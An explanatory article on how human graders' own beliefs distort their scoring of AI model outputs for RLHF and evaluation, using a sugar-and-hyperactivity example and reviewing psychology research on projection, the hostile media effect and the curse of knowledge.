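# How graders' own beliefs affect their judgments of what an AI model claimed

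## What graders are asked to judge, and where a belief can enter

AI developers pay people, called graders, to score what their models write. A grader might pick the better of two chatbot answers, mark a statement true or false, or give a reply four points out of five for accuracy. Developers use the scores to train models and to measure how good they are. Someone who grades an answer about diet or taxes usually already has a view on the subject, and that belief can affect the score in several ways, some legitimate and some not.

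The people who do this work include laid-off professionals, underemployed writers, full-time workers with a side job, and recent graduates with advanced degrees, according to Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026). Mercor, a company that hires professionals to produce training data, says about 30,000 people work on its platform each week, according to a Chinese news feature, 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026). The feature follows a former content marketer, under the pseudonym Katya, who scored conversations between a chatbot and its users on criteria such as how well the chatbot followed instructions and whether its tone was right. Her job offer set the onboarding call for 45 minutes after she signed the contract. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by the union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity, lists time pressure and inadequate training among the working conditions of US data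 workers.

Some graders work under much better conditions. In *Play Favorites* (2025), a paper on AI models that score other models' outputs, three trained in-house raters scored every output, and the researchers averaged their scores. The researchers removed raters who kept failing attention checks. They also compared the raters with a more experienced team on 210 randomly chosen items, where the raters' accuracy averaged 91 percent. Checks like these catch carelessness and misunderstood guidelines, but they would not catch a mistaken belief that the raters and the experienced team both held.

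### What the scores are for

The best-known use of graders' scores in training is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce outputs that graders would probably prefer. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes three steps. Developers first train a language model that can follow users' questions. They then collect human preferences and train a second model to predict them. Finally, they adjust the language model to score well with the second model. RLHF is now one part of a longer process that also includes training on tasks, such as mathematics, where a computer can check the answer.

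That second model is the reward model. It gives each output a score r, and the standard formula, as *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) sets it out, turns the difference between two scores into the probability that a grader prefers output y₁ to output y₂ in reply to a prompt x:

P(y₁ ≻ y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

The logistic function σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, so equal scores mean a 50 percent chance and a lead of two points means about 88 percent. The formula doesn't include a grader's reasons for her choice. It also assumes that all graders share one set of preferences, although *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, points out that they differ in expertise, attention and values.

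Scalable oversight is the attempt to help people correctly judge the work of AI systems more capable than they are. The usual strategy is to reduce a hard judgment to easier ones that people can make reliably, for instance by having a second AI system look for flaws in the first one's answer. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) illustrates the difficulty with the example of a person trying to judge the quality of a move by AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, and adds that people "may be systematically biased even for fairly simple questions".

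All of this depends on human judgment, and in May 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, published an argument that researchers have neglected it. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, in *AI alignment is a human problem*, take alignment to be the challenge of getting AI systems to behave as people prefer. People curate the training data, state the preferences that models learn from, audit the finished systems and watch over them while they work. Yet the cognitive and social side of these judgments remains, in the paper's words, "strikingly under-examined". The authors propose a research programme on five bottlenecks:

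- biased and context-sensitive judgment
- plural and contested values
- limited attention and throughput
- limited counterfactual reasoning
- expertise-limited verification

This is an argument for research, and it does not measure how much damage any of the five does. Graders' beliefs fall mostly under biased judgment, and they matter more where graders lack the expertise to check an answer. AISI's *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda, is more explicit and lists "idiosyncratic priors" first among the ways people could introduce systematic error into a training signal. Psychologists have studied biased judgment for decades, but *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, a workshop proposal by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, observes that hardly anyone has applied that work to grading open-ended text.

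### Four questions behind one score

Suppose a parent asks a chatbot about sweets, and the reply says, "Controlled trials have not found that sugar makes children hyperactive, though many parents report it." The grader scoring it is certain that sugar does make children hyperactive, because she believes she has seen it happen at birthday parties.

A grader's form may have a single box marked "accuracy", which can stand for any of four questions that don't all have the same answer.

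| Question | What settles it | Answer for the sugar sentence |
|---|---|---|
| What does the output claim? | A careful reading of the text | That trials have not found the effect, and that many parents report it |
| Is the claim true? | The best available evidence | Yes |
| Does a given source support it? | That source alone | It depends on the source |
| Does the grader agree? | The grader's own opinion | No, she is sure that sugar has the effect |

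The claim is what a careful reader would say the output states, which may differ from a particular grader's reading. A source can support a false claim or be irrelevant to a true one, so support is separate from truth. In some grading tasks, graders judge only support and are told to leave truth aside.

Graders are rarely asked whether they agree with a claim, but that is the question they can answer fastest. In this case, the grader disagrees because of a belief about sugar, but the sentence is about what trials found and what parents report. She could accept all of it without changing her belief.

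### What the evidence on sugar shows

The main evidence is a meta-analysis, a study that pools the results of earlier ones. *The effect of sugar on behavior or cognition in children* (Wolraich and colleagues, 1995) included only trials that gave children a known quantity of sugar, compared it with an artificially sweetened placebo, and kept the children, their parents and the research staff from knowing which was which. Sixteen reports with 23 studies qualified. Across 14 kinds of measurement, average effects ranged from −0.14 for direct observation of behaviour to +0.30 for academic tests, and the 95 percent confidence interval included zero in every case. Wolraich and colleagues concluded that sugar does not affect children's behaviour or cognitive performance, but they did not rule out a small effect, or an effect on some children. "Have not found" is therefore the right wording for the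 chatbot, because "have proved that there is none" would be too strong.

The trial in *Effects of diets high in sucrose or aspartame* compared three diets in children chosen as the most likely to react, those whom adults had described as sugar-sensitive. It found no significant difference on any of 39 behavioural and cognitive measures.

The grader does have some grounds for the belief, though. *Nutritional Criminology* objects that sugar-industry groups paid for some of the influential trials and that the placebo, aspartame, was itself suspected of disturbing behaviour. If both sugar and aspartame do harm, a trial comparing them could find no difference. Shi, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Sugar-sweetened beverage consumption and attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder symptoms in children and adolescents*, pooled nine newer studies of what children eat in ordinary life, with 461,109 participants.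 The odds of attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) or related symptoms were 23 percent higher among those who drank more sugary drinks. But nobody assigned these children their drinks, and the symptoms may have led them to choose more sugary ones. Panayotova and Hachmeriyan (2026), in *Dietary Carbohydrates and ADHD Symptoms*, cite a cohort in which ADHD symptoms predicted a worse diet later on, but diet did not predict symptoms. None of the ten intervention studies in their review tested sugar by itself. This evidence bears on whether sugar has an effect, but the chatbot's sentence about controlled trials is accurate whether or not it does.

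Many parents believe that sugar causes ADHD. A Chinese survey, *Do Parents of Children with ADHD Know the Disease?*, found that nearly a third of parents in Zhejiang thought so, and it cites an American survey in which 43 percent did. Expectation may explain part of this. *Effects of sugar ingestion expectancies on mother-child interactions* (Hoover and Milich, 1994) studied 35 boys aged five to seven whose mothers considered them sugar-sensitive. Every boy received a placebo, but mothers who were told that their son had just had a large dose of sugar rated him as significantly more hyperactive than the other mothers rated theirs. They also stayed physically closer to him and tended to criticise him more, so some of the boys may have behaved differently. The study did not involve AI, but it shows that a false belief can change a rating. It leaves open whether the belief did so by changing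 what the mothers saw.

A belief this common is also a problem for the usual remedy of hiring more graders. Macdonald, Germine and colleagues (2017), in *Dispelling the Myth*, asked American volunteers whether children are less attentive after sugary drinks or snacks, a belief closely related to the one about hyperactivity. Among the general public 59 percent said yes, as did 50 percent of educators and 39 percent of people who had taken many neuroscience courses. If three graders are drawn at random from a population where 59 percent hold a belief, believers will be in the majority about 63 percent of the time. With 101 graders, the figure is about 97 percent. If the belief sways their verdicts, many graders will make a mistake in the same direction, and adding graders will not remove this shared error. Hiring from the neuroscience group would lower the three-person figure only to about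 34 percent.

### Three points of entry

A grader has to read the output, fill in some of what it leaves unsaid, and reach a verdict, which is the score or label she records. Her belief can affect any of these steps. We call the effect projection when it changes her reading, imputation when it changes what she fills in, and belief bias when it changes her verdict. These are working definitions, as psychologists use "projection" and "imputation" loosely, sometimes for the same thing.

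*Projection* occurs when a grader's own view changes how she reads what the output stated. Suppose the form asks the sugar grader to restate the output's claim in her own words, and she writes, "The evidence is mixed, but sugar probably does affect children." The chatbot mentioned the parents' reports without endorsing them, but she has read the mention as an endorsement. The shift is usually towards the grader's own view, as it is here, but it can also be away from it. If the sentence had annoyed her, she might have written that the chatbot accuses parents of making things up, which it doesn't do either.

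*Imputation* is adding something the output did not state, based on one's own beliefs, or assuming the model knows what one knows oneself. The sentence does not explain why the trial results differ from parents' views. The grader thinks the trials used too little sugar, and she records this as the chatbot's explanation. Or she reasons that everybody knows about sugar, so the model must too, and she marks the answer down as evasive. In both cases she understood the output but added her own belief to it.

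A grader shows *belief bias* when she reads the output correctly but judges it by whether she agrees with it, instead of by the standard on the form. This time the grader has the 1995 meta-analysis beside her and has to judge whether it supports the statement about trials. She can repeat the statement accurately and has read the meta-analysis's conclusion, but she ticks "not supported" because she believes the statement is wrong.

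The same belief can push a grader's score in opposite directions. If she projects her opinion onto the chatbot's answer, she may think it agrees with her and give it full marks. If she reads the answer correctly but scores it by whether she agrees, she gives it a low mark. A hundred graders with her opinion could split between these two errors, and their average score might look reasonable. A low mark is also hard to interpret, because a grader may give one out of belief bias or because she suspects the model is being evasive.

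### When a grader's own knowledge belongs in the verdict

Graders should still use what they know when they are asked whether a claim is true. Answering that question takes knowledge, which is why developers often hire experts. *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026) uses physicians' annotations as its benchmark. A doctor who sees a dangerous dose in a medical answer should mark it wrong, whether or not she was given reference material.

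The same knowledge is out of place when graders judge what the output claims or whether a given source supports it. A doctor who knows that a statement is true may wrongly mark it as supported even though the cited paper never mentions it.

A false belief is harder to deal with. If a grader must judge whether a claim is true without being given evidence, she can rely only on what she believes, and "it is true" feels the same to her as "I agree." If she honestly applies a mistaken belief, she is following the instructions, so telling her to be more objective won't help much, though showing her the trials might. When the work is difficult enough, nobody has that evidence, which is why *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) treats human approval on such tasks as no indication of correctness.

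Which of these faults a grader has committed depends on the form's instructions, and a box marked "accuracy" often doesn't make the standard clear. The sugar grader could say she marked the sentence down because a hurried parent would conclude that sugar is harmless. That is a complaint about the impression the answer leaves, and some developers would want that feedback. Unless the form states which standard to apply, her low mark can't be attributed to belief bias with confidence.

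## Projection: reading one's own view into what was said

The grader in the sugar example took a mention of parents' reports for an endorsement, which made the chatbot's answer seem closer to her own opinion. On a scale from 0 (sugar has no effect on children's behaviour) to 10 (it has a strong effect), a careful reader might place the chatbot's answer at 2, while the grader's own view is at 9. If she places the answer at 5, closer to her view, psychologists call the shift assimilation. If the answer annoys her and she places it at 0, farther from her view, they call the shift contrast.

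Both count as projection only when the grader's own view causes the shift. A tired grader with no opinion about sugar could also place the answer at 5 by mistake, so one person's misreading can't show projection. Researchers have to compare how people with different views read the same words. They also need an independent account of what the words mean to know whose reading shifted.

Psychologists often use "projection" more broadly, for the habit of assuming that other people think as we do. Welborn, Dieffenbach and Lieberman (2023), in *Default egocentrism*, asked 23 students to give their own attitudes on 30 political and social issues and to estimate those of an ordinary student at their university. The students overestimated support for their own positions by about 11 points on a 100-point scale. This is closer to imputation, because the students were guessing at views nobody had stated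 to them.

### When a text seems closer and when it seems further away

Social judgment theory, which the psychologists Muzafer Sherif and Carl Hovland developed in the 1950s, predicts when each shift will happen. It describes a person's attitude as a set of ranges instead of a single point. Her latitude of acceptance contains the position she likes best and any others she finds acceptable. Her latitude of rejection contains the positions she finds objectionable. She may have no firm feeling about the rest. In *Some Needed Concepts in the Study of Social Attitudes*, Sherif predicts that she will assimilate a text whose position is close to her latitude of acceptance and contrast one whose position is well outside it.

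Commitment matters because committed people accept fewer positions. In the month before the 1956 US presidential election, Sherif and his colleagues gave 406 students nine statements, ranging from one calling a Republican victory "absolutely essential" to one saying the same of a Democratic victory. The students marked the statements they accepted and the ones they found objectionable. The overwhelming majority of those near either extreme rejected more statements than they accepted, while moderates showed no such marked pattern. A moderate can therefore accept a middle-of-the-road text that a partisan finds objectionable. In an earlier experiment on alcohol prohibition in Oklahoma, the same group of researchers found that moderates and people with extreme views judged a middle-of-the-road message differently.

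According to this theory, the sugar grader, who is certain of her view, is more likely to overestimate than underestimate how far the answer is from it. But the theory makes a firm prediction about her only if someone measures her latitudes before she reads the answer. Otherwise it can explain a shift in either direction after the fact.

The evidence for the predicted pattern is also mixed. Sherif, Taub and Hovland, in *Assimilation and contrast effects of anchoring stimuli on judgments*, studied assimilation and contrast in people judging weights, where the experimenter knows the right answer. Messages are harder to measure. Marlier, in *A Metric Multidimensional Examination of Social Judgment Predictions*, used a more precise scale than earlier researchers and got results that did not fit the theory. How far readers displaced a message varied linearly, but only slightly, with its distance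 from their own attitude.

### Sorting statements about race

The founding experiments grew out of a worry about attitude scales. The psychologist L. L. Thurstone built such scales by having judges sort statements into piles, from least to most favourable, regardless of whether they agreed with them. His method works only if the judges' own opinions don't affect the sorting.

Hinckley tested that assumption in *The Influence of Individual Opinion on Construction of An Attitude Scale* (1932). He had 850 students, 250 of them Black, sort 114 statements about the social position of Black Americans into eleven piles, then compared where each group placed the statements. The placements of white students prejudiced against Black people correlated at 0.98 with those of sympathetic white students and at 0.935 with those of Black students.

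Correlations that high mean the groups put the statements in nearly the same order, with similar spacing. They would be just as high if one group had moved every statement two piles along, so Hinckley also checked the average difference. It was about a quarter of a pile between the two white groups. The prejudiced students judged the statements slightly more favourable to Black people than the sympathetic students did. Contrast would produce a difference in that direction, but Hinckley thought this one was too small to matter.

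But he had first excluded every judge who put 30 or more statements in one pile. He assumed these judges had been careless, although he noticed that Black students did this especially often.

About twenty years later, Hovland and Sherif gave the same 114 statements to 300 students, roughly a third of them Black. Each student sorted the statements twice, about two weeks apart, once into eleven piles and once into as many piles as the student liked. Students with strong views put a disproportionate number of statements at the extremes, especially the one opposite their own position, and the statements they moved were mainly moderate ones. The students who bunched statements together in the eleven-pile task also made only three or four piles when they could choose. They hadn't known there would be a second session, and carelessness is unlikely to produce such a consistent pattern. Hinckley's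 rule had probably removed the judges who would have shown the effect. A developer who drops graders for bunching their scores could make the same mistake.

Another psychologist, H. S. Upshaw, objected that some of Hovland and Sherif's judges held views outside the range that the statements covered, and that this explained the displacement. LaFave and Sherif responded in *Reference scale and placement of items with the own categories procedure* with a study of 317 students and 25 statements that included both extremes. Only 7 percent of the Black students used five or more piles, compared with 23 percent of the members of a traditional southern fraternity and 36 percent of other white students. With one exception, judges disagreed more about where to place the middling statements than the extreme ones. This suggests that vague or qualified text leaves the most room for a reader's attitude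 to affect the judgment, though it doesn't show which way each group moved the middling statements.

The committed judges may not have misread anything. One "moderate" statement in the follow-up described a man who doesn't mind eating in the same restaurant as Black people as long as they don't sit at his table. It counted as moderate because judges in an earlier test had, on average, placed it near the middle. A Black student who placed it near the segregationist end had arguably understood it well. People's attitudes affected where they placed a statement, but they may have agreed about what it meant and disagreed about what counts as segregationist.

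### The same news, hostile to both sides

Vallone, Ross and Lepper came closer to measuring projection in *The Hostile Media Phenomenon* (1985), because they asked people what news coverage contained as well as what they thought of it. They asked 144 Stanford students about their sympathies in the Middle East, then showed them all the same 36 minutes of American television news about the 1982 massacre of civilians in the Sabra and Shatila refugee camps in Lebanon. Students on each side thought the coverage favoured the other.

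| Average answer | Pro-Israeli students (68) | Neutral or mixed students (49) | Pro-Arab students (27) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall treatment of Israel (1 = biased against, 9 = biased in favour) | 2.9 | 3.8 | 6.7 |
| References to Israel that were favourable | 16% | 19% | 42% |
| References to Israel that were unfavourable | 57% | 54% | 26% |
| Neutral viewers who would become more negative towards Israel | 68% | 65% | 37% |

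This pattern, in which opposed partisans each find the same coverage biased against their own side, is called the hostile media effect. It could arise even if everyone perceived the programmes identically, because someone who thinks the facts overwhelmingly favour her side will find an even-handed report unfair without misreading it. But partisans might also perceive different content, which would be projection in the direction of contrast.

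The students' answers about favourable and unfavourable references suggest that the two sides perceived different content. When Vallone and colleagues controlled for perceived content, the sides still disagreed about how biased the programmes were, so they must also have had different standards of fairness. A bias rating depends on both the content a student perceived and the student's standard of fairness, so no one could work out what the student perceived from that rating alone.

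The researchers had no independent analysis of the coverage, so they couldn't say which camp was wrong about it. The neutral students' answers were close to those of the pro-Israeli students, but Vallone and colleagues warned against concluding that the pro-Arab students had misread the coverage, because American students who called themselves neutral may have leaned towards Israel without realising it. The students also answered after the programmes had finished, so they may have noticed the same things and remembered different ones. This should be less of a problem for a grader, who usually has the text in front of her.

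The forecast about neutral viewers is easier to check. In a later study of news about the war in Lebanon, nonpartisan students watched the footage that partisans had seen, and the students' attitudes to Israel and the Palestine Liberation Organization did not change. Partisans on both sides may overestimate how easily such coverage sways other people.

The effect depends on people caring about the subject. Before the Beirut study, Vallone and colleagues showed articles about the 1980 US presidential election to supporters of the two main candidates and found no general tendency to see hostile bias. Few of those participants felt strongly, and the election was over. Later attempts to reproduce the effect with the abortion controversy gave weak and inconsistent results. Graders may well have no strong feelings about most of what they score.

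Stanford students who rated themselves as better informed saw more bias against their own side, with correlations of 0.31 among pro-Israeli students and 0.41 among pro-Arab students. The researchers suggest that people who know more can think of more that the programmes left out. But knowledge was self-rated, and the students who claimed the most also tended to be the most emotionally involved, so the study doesn't show that expertise makes people worse readers. It does give developers reason to doubt that hiring knowledgeable graders will be enough to prevent this bias on a contested subject.

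### Three explanations of perceived agreement

Political scientists found a related problem in surveys of voters. People who support a candidate tend to say that he agrees with them. In 1972, writing about the Vietnam War as an election issue, Benjamin Page and Richard Brody pointed out that this has at least three possible explanations. Voters may project their own views onto a candidate they like, he may have persuaded them of his views, or they may have come to like him because they thought he agreed with them.

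People's liking for those who seem to agree with them can produce the same pattern as projection. Imagine 400 voters, half in favour of a war and half against it, and a candidate so vague that half of each group hears him as for the war and half as against it. Many of these voters mishear him, but none of them is projecting, because their own opinions don't affect what they hear. Now suppose each voter supports the candidate if he seems to agree with her and opposes him if he doesn't. All 200 supporters will say that he shares their view, which looks like assimilation, and all 200 opponents will say that he holds the opposite view, which looks like contrast.

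Panel surveys, which question the same people more than once, can help to establish whether voters' opinions or their perceptions of a candidate came first. If voters' opinions at the first interview predict changes in where they think the candidate stands, that points to projection. If where they think the candidate stands predicts changes in their opinions, that points to persuasion. Gabriel Lenz's *Follow the Leader?* (2012) found a good deal of persuasion in such data, with voters often adopting the positions of politicians they already favoured. Jon Krosnick tested the projection hypothesis on Americans' perceptions of presidential candidates in 1990 and found little support for it. Earlier surveys had probably made projection look more common than it is.

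Experiments can rule out more explanations. If researchers record people's views before giving everyone the same text, the text can't have produced those views, and nobody chose it because they liked its content. The Beirut study met both conditions, so the remaining doubt was about standards and memory.

Grading AI outputs is partly like such an experiment, since a grader normally scores whatever the developer assigns to her. But unless somebody records her opinion first, persuasion could explain why she says an answer agrees with her. She might read a convincing answer about sugar, change her mind, and then correctly report the agreement. With ordinary chatbot users, the agreement may also be real because a model can adapt its answer to an opinion the user has expressed.

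### Perceived slant in AI answers

Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall studied how people with opposing politics judge AI outputs. They put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies, then showed Americans pairs of answers, without naming the models, and asked about partisan slant. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports 180,126 evaluations by 10,007 people, an average of 18 each.

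Democrats and Republicans mostly agreed on which way the models' answers leaned. *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) reports that for 18 of the 30 questions, both groups saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. Republicans saw a stronger slant than Democrats did, and they saw it in the models of all eight companies, while Democrats saw it in those of seven. This isn't the hostile media effect, which would have led Democrats to see the answers as right-leaning.

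Projection could account for some of the difference in degree, if Republicans read mildly left-leaning answers as further from their own views than they were. But people can also understand an answer the same way and disagree about where the political centre is. A Republican who puts the centre further to the right will see more slant in the same answer.

A slant rating can't show whether a reader misread an answer, because it doesn't record what the reader thought the answer claimed. When asked about the death penalty, a model made by the Chinese company Alibaba answered that the United States should abolish it because it gives people no second chance. Participants saw the answer as left-leaning. As Harrison notes, it did not mention victims' families or whether executions deter crime. Someone could repeat every sentence accurately and still call the answer slanted because of what it left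 out.

Agreement between the parties doesn't prove that both read the answers correctly, either. If an answer were perfectly balanced, Republicans who contrasted it with their own views and Democrats who assimilated it to theirs would both place it too far to the left. This is possible in principle, but some of the results suggest that participants were responding to the text. When the researchers instructed models to be neutral, people saw less slant in the new answers, and the change was especially clear among Republicans. Participants also rated companies' models differently without seeing which company had made them. They rated OpenAI's models as the most slanted and Google's as the least. Reputation can't easily explain these ratings, since participants ranked the models from Elon Musk's xAI second for left-leaning slant, although the company advertises its commitment to unbiased output.

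The study also provides little evidence about accuracy. Its questions were mostly about values, which facts alone can't settle, and Hall points out that an answer people find neutral may be factually wrong. He and his colleagues plan to test questions where the facts are clear, which would be closer to the sugar example.

### When readers missed a chatbot's disagreement

Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026), in *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, asked people whether a chatbot had agreed with them, which is much closer to a reading task. The 1,983 participants, all American Democrats or Republicans, each chose a political issue, wrote down a position on it, and discussed it with a chatbot for up to four exchanges. The researchers randomly assigned the chatbot to speak for the participant's own party or the other one, and to agree or disagree with the participant's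 position.

Right after the conversation, participants said whether the chatbot had mostly agreed or disagreed with their views. 73 percent gave the answer that matched the chatbot's instructions, and 527 did not. The share who recognised the intended stance varied widely between the four versions.

| Party the chatbot spoke for | Chatbot instructed to agree | Chatbot instructed to disagree |
|---|---|---|
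| Participant's own party | 96.5% | 53.6% |
| The other party | 81.5% | 62.8% |

Across both parties, about 11 percent of participants missed intended agreement and about 42 percent missed intended disagreement. People were worst at noticing disagreement from their own side, and they noticed agreement less often when it came from the other side. We would expect both results if readers interpreted their own party's words as closer to their own views than intended (assimilation) and the other party's words as further away (contrast).

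Kim and colleagues suggest a simpler explanation for the missed disagreement. They had designed the chatbot to be civil, and its respectful tone may have made its objections seem less like opposition. A reply that begins by acknowledging the user's concerns can sound like agreement, whatever the user believes.

The experiment doesn't show which of these explanations is right, because participants did not all read the same text. The chatbot replied to each person's own statement, and its instructions named its party, so it may have disagreed more gently when it shared the participant's party. It may also have conceded enough during a conversation that "mostly agreed" became a fair description. The question was also ambiguous. A Democrat who had argued about tariffs with a Democratic chatbot could reasonably say that it mostly agreed with her views, if she was thinking of her views in general.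 Persuasion is less likely, since participants' own positions on the issue hardly changed.

What people thought the chatbot had said affected the study's other results. The study measured affective polarization, or how much warmer people feel towards their own party than towards the other, with each rated from 0 to 100. A chatbot from the other party that disagreed with participants appeared to reduce this gap by about 3 points compared with one from their own party that agreed. Among participants who had recognised the chatbot's stance, the reduction was only 1.8 points and no longer statistically significant. Those participants may have differed from the rest in other ways, but some of the original effect may have come from people who hadn't realised that the chatbot disagreed.

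Nobody seems to have tested this more directly by giving readers with opposing views the same AI answer and asking them to write down what it claimed. The closest available evidence is the missed disagreements, which come from people discussing their own opinions with a chatbot. A grader who scores a stranger's exchange and can reread it before answering may make fewer mistakes of this kind.

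## Imputation: supplying what the output left out

One mistake a grader can make when filling in what an output left unsaid is to add content. The sugar grader did this when she thought the trials used too little sugar and recorded that view as the chatbot's explanation.

A grader can also credit the model with her own knowledge or reasons. Suppose another grader trusts the trials because they used a placebo. She gives the answer a high mark for reasoning because she assumes the chatbot had the same reason, although it never mentioned a placebo. She could make this mistake and still restate the answer perfectly, so it would show only in the mark.

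A grader who projects her view onto an answer misreads words she can point to. The sugar grader instead added the idea that the trials used too little sugar, which the answer never mentioned. A researcher might therefore ask graders about omitted statements as well as stated ones. Imputation may also be harder for a grader to notice on her own, because rereading can correct a misreading, but the text often contains nothing that contradicts what she added.

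### Starting from one's own knowledge

The psychologist Raymond Nickerson's *How We Know—and Sometimes Misjudge—What Others Know* (1999) is an influential account of how people estimate what others know. A person starts with a model of her own knowledge. She takes out whatever she thinks is unusual about it, such as the vocabulary of her profession, and is left with a rough idea of what people in general know. She then adjusts this for what she knows about the particular person, and keeps adjusting as they talk. Nickerson considered this a reasonable method, since people share a great deal of knowledge. It goes wrong because they usually adjust too little and often don't realise which parts of their knowledge are unusual.

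A grader who applies this method to an AI model has less information to adjust with. A colleague who can quote the results of a trial almost certainly knows what a placebo is, because people tend to learn the basics first, but experience with people is a less reliable guide to what a model will get right.

Psychologists disagree about whether people start from their own knowledge when they judge what others know. *Predicting others' knowledge* reports three experiments supporting the view that people weigh whatever cues are available and don't automatically rely on their own knowledge. For a grader, one such cue might be how fluent the answer is. If fluency makes her overestimate what the model knows, that mistake isn't imputation, because her own knowledge didn't cause it. To show imputation, researchers have to change what people know and keep everything else the same.

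### The curse of knowledge

Camerer, Loewenstein and Weber (1989), in *The Curse of Knowledge in Economic Settings*, did this with money at stake. They had 51 students read a report on each of eight real companies and forecast its earnings for 1980. Other students read the same reports with the actual earnings filled in and tried to guess the first group's average forecast. They earned money for each guess within 10 percent. They should have ignored the actual earnings, which the forecasters had not seen, but their guesses were too close to them. Camerer and his colleagues called this the curse of knowledge and described it with a simple formula:

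guess = w × actual earnings + (1 − w) × average forecast

A student's w is 0 if she ignores what she knows and 1 if she assumes that everybody knew it. If the forecasters expected $3.00 a share on average and the company earned $4.00, a guess of $3.40 gives a w of 0.4. Another 31 students guessed the average forecast without seeing the actual earnings, and their guesses showed no consistent error, so knowing the earnings caused the bias.

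One of the company reports suggests how this happens. It said that an acquisition had reduced Diamond Shamrock's 1979 earnings by about 30 cents a share and that the impact should be smaller in 1980. Earnings then rose from $3.37 to $3.66 a share. To someone who knows about the rise, the remark looks like an obvious clue, and she may think the forecasters must have used it. A grader who knows the right answer to a question could find a similar clue in a vague reply and conclude that the model had worked out the answer.

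In this experiment, students who learned the correct figure after every guess were as biased as those who didn't. But when groups of nine students bought and sold certificates whose value depended on the average forecast, their guesses were about half as biased. Camerer and colleagues found that the less biased students traded slightly more often than the others, which may have moved prices in the right direction. On a panel where each grader has one vote, the less biased graders can't gain extra influence this way.

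### A smaller effect than it first seemed

The best-known test of whether adults attribute their own knowledge to others comes from Susan Birch and Paul Bloom's *The curse of knowledge in reasoning about false beliefs* (2007). In its story, Vicki puts her violin in a blue container and leaves the room. Her sister moves the violin to another container and rearranges all four, so that a red one now stands where the blue one was. Participants estimate how likely Vicki is to look in each container first. Some know that the violin is in the red container, while others know only that it has moved, but Vicki knows equally little in both versions. The first group gave a 34 percent chance that she would look in the red container first, compared with 23 percent in the second group.

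Ryskin and Brown-Schmidt (2014), in *Do Adults Show a Curse of Knowledge in False-Belief Reasoning?*, repeated the experiment seven times with larger samples.

| Experiment | Average rating for the red container, knowing the violin was there | Average rating without knowing |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 34% | 23% |
| Replication 1 | 22.8% | 23.2% |
| Replication 2 | 33.4% | 22.2% |
| Replication 3 | 28.9% | 25.2% |
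| Replication 4 | 24.3% | 22.3% |
| Replication 5 | 27.0% | 21.0% |
| Replication 6 | 30.9% | 28.2% |
| Replication 7 | 22.1% | 16.5% |

The difference was clearly significant in the second and seventh replications and borderline in the fifth. Across all seven, the effect was 0.20 standard deviations, less than half the original 0.47. Ryskin and Brown-Schmidt also doubted that the task measures only what it is supposed to. In the second replication, people who knew that the violin was in the purple container also gave the red one a high rating, which their knowledge can't explain. FORRT's *The Curse of Knowledge in Reasoning About False Beliefs*, an entry in an online catalogue of replications, lists a student's further attempt, which failed.

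Later experiments found a somewhat larger effect. In *Does social distance modulate adults’ egocentric biases when reasoning about false beliefs?*, Farrar and Ostojić (2018) tested 1,308 people in three experiments with a ball instead of a violin, and estimated the effect at 0.31 standard deviations when the character was human. They also tried a dog, which was behind a window and couldn't have smelled the ball. In their largest experiment, knowledge of the ball's location raised the average rating for that place from 28 to 41 percent when the character resembled the participant, and from 32 to 42 percent when it was a dog. The bias about the dog appeared in two of the three experiments. An earlier study had found that Germans showed no bias about a Turkish character, so a difference between participant and character may sometimes reduce the bias. But the results for the dog suggest that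 people can attribute their own knowledge to a mind very unlike theirs, though none of these participants were judging an AI model.

In some tasks the bias is small or absent. Samuel, Frohnwieser and colleagues (2020), in *Reduced egocentric bias when perspective-taking compared with working from rules*, showed 38 people coloured discs passing under a blue filter. Half judged the colour they had seen through the filter, and the other half judged the colour the experimenter opposite had seen. Seeing a disc's true colour beforehand changed their answers by only a pixel or two on the response scale. In a second experiment, people leaned towards the true colour when they couldn't see the filtered disc, though not when they were told to imagine how it looked to someone else. Judging colours is very different from grading chatbot answers, but a grader is in a similar position, because she can see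 what the output stated but not what it left out.

### Hearing sarcasm that isn't in the message

An experiment on sarcasm is closer to grading because it concerns what a message conveys. In *Lifting the curse of knowing*, Damen, van Amelsvoort and colleagues (2021) gave 142 students stories about Tom, who leaves voicemails for his friends. In one, he has been to a dull dance class and tells a friend, who doesn't know it was dull, that he "can't think of better ways to spend my Tuesday evenings". The students rated how she would take the message, from 1 (definitely sincere) to 7 (definitely sarcastic), and later rated it again. Without feedback, their second ratings averaged 3.75 when they knew Tom was being sarcastic and 3.11 when they knew he was sincere, even though his friends had no way of knowing which he was.

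Some students learned after their first rating how far off they had been. This lowered their second ratings to 1.79 and 1.37, but the two still differed. Others read what the friend did next, such as looking forward to joining Tom at the class, and their ratings were 1.43 in both cases. These students had just read how the friend took the message, which makes the match less impressive. Damen and colleagues, who also ran a second experiment with one rating per story, conclude that only describing the friend's reaction reduced the bias. A developer could try something similar by showing expert graders what ordinary readers took an answer to mean.

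The experiments suggest that people have a small and fairly common tendency to attribute their own knowledge to others. This tendency would change few individual scores, but it could produce a shared error if it biases graders who know the answer in the same direction.

### What a reader ought to supply

Readers have to fill in some of what a text leaves out. In *Revisiting Human-Agent Communication*, Kopp and Krämer (2021) review research on conversation and argue that listeners construct a speaker's meaning, relying heavily on the situation, rather than simply decoding it from the words.

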